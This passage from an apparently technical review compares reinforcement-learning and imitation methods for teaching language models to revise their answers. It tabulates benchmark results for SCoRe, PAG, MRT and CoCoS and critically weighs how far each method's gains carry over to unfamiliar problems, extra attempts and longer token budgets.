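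*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* cites this work to explain a similar pattern among the methods it compares with CoCoS. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on one-turn and two-turn examples raised its second-attempt accuracy on MBPP from 11.0% to 23.6% but lowered it on HumanEval from 15.2% to 12.8%. CoCoS, which uses reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on HumanEval to 39.6%.

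Both comparisons are between imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use either outcome rewards or improvement bonuses, so its advantage over imitation could apply to both. Chu and colleagues' result makes it less plausible that a model needs an improvement bonus to do well under new rules, but it gives little evidence about whether adding one would help.

### The two rewards on the same benchmarks

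Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and compared SCoRe with plain two-attempt training on four benchmarks. SCoRe averaged half a point higher, but the results on individual benchmarks are more informative. Each cell gives the accuracy of first and final answers, in percent.

| Training | MATH500 | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
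|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 → 76.1 | 35.9 → 35.6 | 11.1 → 11.8 | 7.6 → 7.8 |
| Single attempts | 79.5 → 80.2 | 36.5 → 37.1 | 13.2 → 14.1 | 9.6 → 10.6 |
| Two attempts, correctness only | 80.0 → 81.2 | 35.3 → 35.4 | 15.8 → 17.3 | 11.9 → 13.8 |
| SCoRe | 79.5 → 81.5 | 36.7 → 37.7 | 13.1 → 16.6 | 10.0 → 14.0 |
| PAG | 80.3 → 82.3 | 37.0 → 37.2 | 16.6 → 18.4 | 11.4 → 15.1 |

Averaged over the two years of AIME, revising added 3.75 points for SCoRe and 1.7 for correctness-only training. But SCoRe's first answers scored 2.3 points lower, so its final answers were still a quarter of a point lower. On these problems, the choice of training had more effect on whether the model reached the right answer before or after revising than on how often it reached it.

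SCoRe's lead in the overall average comes mostly from MinervaMath, whose university-level science problems are probably the least like the training set. SCoRe finished 2.3 points ahead of correctness-only training there and slightly ahead of PAG. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that SCoRe helps more on less familiar problems, but the 2.3-point lead amounts to about six problems out of 272, and more than half of it was already present in the first answers.

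The comparison also doesn't isolate the bonus. The SCoRe model went through Stage I, and the correctness-only model did not.

MRT offers a closer match. Qu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with and without the progress reward on the same 919 AIME problems from 1989 to 2023. MRT's lead over GRPO on new AIME problems came mostly from the 2024 set. The other three benchmarks test whether training on this narrow set affected performance elsewhere:

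| Training | AMC 2023 (%) | MinervaMath (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.0 | 24.6 | 85.2 | 64.3 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 24.7 | 84.9 | 63.7 |
| MRT | 83.1 | 24.2 | 85.1 | 64.1 |

Qu and colleagues conclude from the AMC result that MRT is more robust on unfamiliar problems. The AMC is the easier competition that leads to the AIME, and they call it only "somewhat out-of-distribution". MRT's lead of 1.6 points is less than one problem on the 40-problem test. On MinervaMath, GRPO was half a point ahead. Neither method improved the average across the three benchmarks, so it is more accurate to say that training on AIME problems did little harm under either reward.

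With the weaker R1-Distill model and a more varied set of 4,000 training problems, the progress reward (MRT) led GRPO by 2.4 points on AMC, 0.4 on MinervaMath and 0.1 on MATH500. MRT also used more computation in training, so even here the reward was not the only difference between the two methods.

The experiments with CoCoS show that an advantage on familiar problems can shrink on unfamiliar ones. Its researchers compared it with a version that trained only the second attempt. In that version, the first attempt's score acts as a baseline, so the reward in effect depends only on the quality of the second answer. Each table cell gives accuracy at the first and second attempts. ODEX consists of Python tasks that use a wide range of code libraries.

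| Model and training | MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) | ODEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, starting model | 16.6 → 20.2 | 21.3 → 21.3 | 27.3 → 27.6 |
| Second attempt only | 36.4 → 55.4 | 23.2 → 25.6 | 23.6 → 30.5 |
| CoCoS | 48.2 → 60.4 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 26.2 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, starting model | 10.4 → 11.0 | 15.2 → 15.2 | 13.2 → 12.8 |
| Second attempt only | 16.6 → 16.4 | 8.5 → 8.5 | 19.8 → 21.9 |
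| CoCoS | 57.2 → 59.4 | 34.1 → 39.6 | 23.2 → 25.1 |

For DeepSeek-Coder, CoCoS finished five points ahead on MBPP, one problem behind on HumanEval and 0.9 points ahead on ODEX. It raised the starting model's final accuracy by 40 points on MBPP but by less than four on each of the other two benchmarks. Much of the improvement on MBPP, where it was trained, must have been specific to that benchmark, including its format.

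CoCoS has a large lead on HumanEval with Llama, but the other version had already done badly on MBPP. The lead is therefore better evidence of whether training worked than of how well its results carried over. The two versions also differ in whether they train the first attempt.

Partial credit for wrong programs did carry over to ODEX. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with pass-or-fail scores, it went from 23.0% to 25.7% on ODEX. When they gave credit for each test passed, it went from 23.0% to 28.9%. Both versions rewarded improvement between attempts, so this experiment supports using a finer measure of correctness, but doesn't test the bonus for improvement.

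### More attempts or tokens than in training

A model trained to revise once might keep improving if asked to revise again. Kumar and colleagues tested this on MATH with ten attempts. The untrained Gemini model never improved on its first attempt, and the Pair-SFT model did not improve after its second. The SCoRe model improved slightly more after its second attempt, then levelled off.

If the rates at which the model fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones had stayed constant, its accuracy would have risen from 64.4% on the second attempt to 68.1% on the third and about 81% on the tenth. It actually rose only slightly, so the model must have become much worse at fixing the answers that were still wrong. By then it had probably fixed the easy mistakes and was left with ones it could not recognize. Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that repeated revision quickly produces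 responses unlike those the model saw in training.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with eight attempts, comparing PAG, SCoRe and a model trained on correctness alone, all of which had trained on two attempts. Accuracy rose modestly with more attempts, and PAG stayed ahead throughout. A version of PAG that skipped the checking step and revised every time nearly caught up with the full method after enough attempts. Training PAG on four attempts instead of two raised its accuracy on the eighth attempt by only 1.0 point.

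CoCoS also kept improving beyond the two turns it was trained on, and it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones at each successive turn. The paper does not report the same test for a reward without the improvement term.

Theory suggests that either reward should do better on unfamiliar problems than imitation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning can make better use of extra computation at test time than supervised fine-tuning or STaR. Kumar and colleagues cite this result and treat extra attempts at self-correction as one form of that computation. The result does not show whether an improvement bonus works better than a correctness reward.

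Qu and colleagues compared MRT with GRPO by training models with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and testing them with up to 32,768. Whenever a model would have stopped, a program added a phrase such as "Wait" to make it continue, up to eight times. On AIME 2025, MRT had the lowest regret at every token budget, including those beyond the training limit.

Accuracy over the extra tokens alone would be a cleaner measure for this purpose than regret, which covers the whole response. Suppose one model averages 40% accuracy over the first 16,000 tokens and another averages 36%, and both then average 45% over the next 16,000. Their averages over the full response are 42.5% and 40.5%, so the first model has the lower regret even though it did no better with the extra tokens.

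The training limit is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues give it as 16,000 tokens in the text, but their list of settings for the reinforcement learning version gives a maximum response length of 24,576. If the list is right, two of the four longer budgets were within the limit.

Outcome rewards did well in another test by Qu and colleagues. They took the version of DeepScaleR trained with an 8,000-token limit and made it continue to 16,000 tokens. Its regret was similar to that of the next version, which had trained with a 16,000-token limit. So a model doesn't always need a progress reward to use twice the token budget it was trained on.

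In the experiments with explicit backtracking, models learned to go back and correct a solution once. The researchers then had them repeat the process many times, which they made possible by keeping only the last 2,048 tokens in view. The test problems were also harder than those in training. Llama-3.1-8B solved about 60% of the training problems within ten tries but only about 30% of the AIME problems in the test. MRT needed fewer tokens than GRPO on this test, so its efficiency carried over to harder problems and longer sequences. Keeping only the latest few steps in view may have helped, since it makes the task in the twentieth round much the same as in the second.

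### Mistakes the model did not make itself

Kumar and colleagues tested their programming models on incorrect code written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The Gemini model repaired 47.3% of the programs before SCoRe training and 60.6% after it. For comparison, they report 43% for GPT-3.5 and 63.2% for GPT-4.

Pair-SFT scored 59.8% on this test, almost as high as SCoRe, even though it had made self-correction worse. So how well a model repairs someone else's code doesn't reliably predict how well it corrects itself. The test also didn't include a model trained only on correctness.

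The ability to find mistakes can carry over to unfamiliar problems without an improvement bonus. Jiang and colleagues tested how well their models judged mathematics solutions from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers. PAG raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 23.9 to 78.5 and the 7B model's from 37.8 to 86.6. They also trained a 1.5B model only to judge fresh answers correctly, with no revision and so no bonus, and it scored 78.1. When it was trained instead on answers that the original model had written before training, it scored 72.0. Fresh examples seem to matter for checking as well as for revising.

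SCoRe's training did not reliably teach models to judge their own answers. When Jiang and colleagues tested this on MATH, the 1.5B model gave the right verdict on only 8.2% of its answers, down from 30.3% before training. It did badly on both right and wrong answers, which suggests that it often failed to give a verdict in the required form. The 7B model improved from 47.5% to 62.5%, but it recognized only 15.2% of its wrong answers.

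Rewording the request to revise is a smaller change. When the CoCoS researchers tried five new wordings, final accuracy on MBPP fell by an average of 0.8 points across three models, so self-correction did not depend heavily on the exact instruction used in training.
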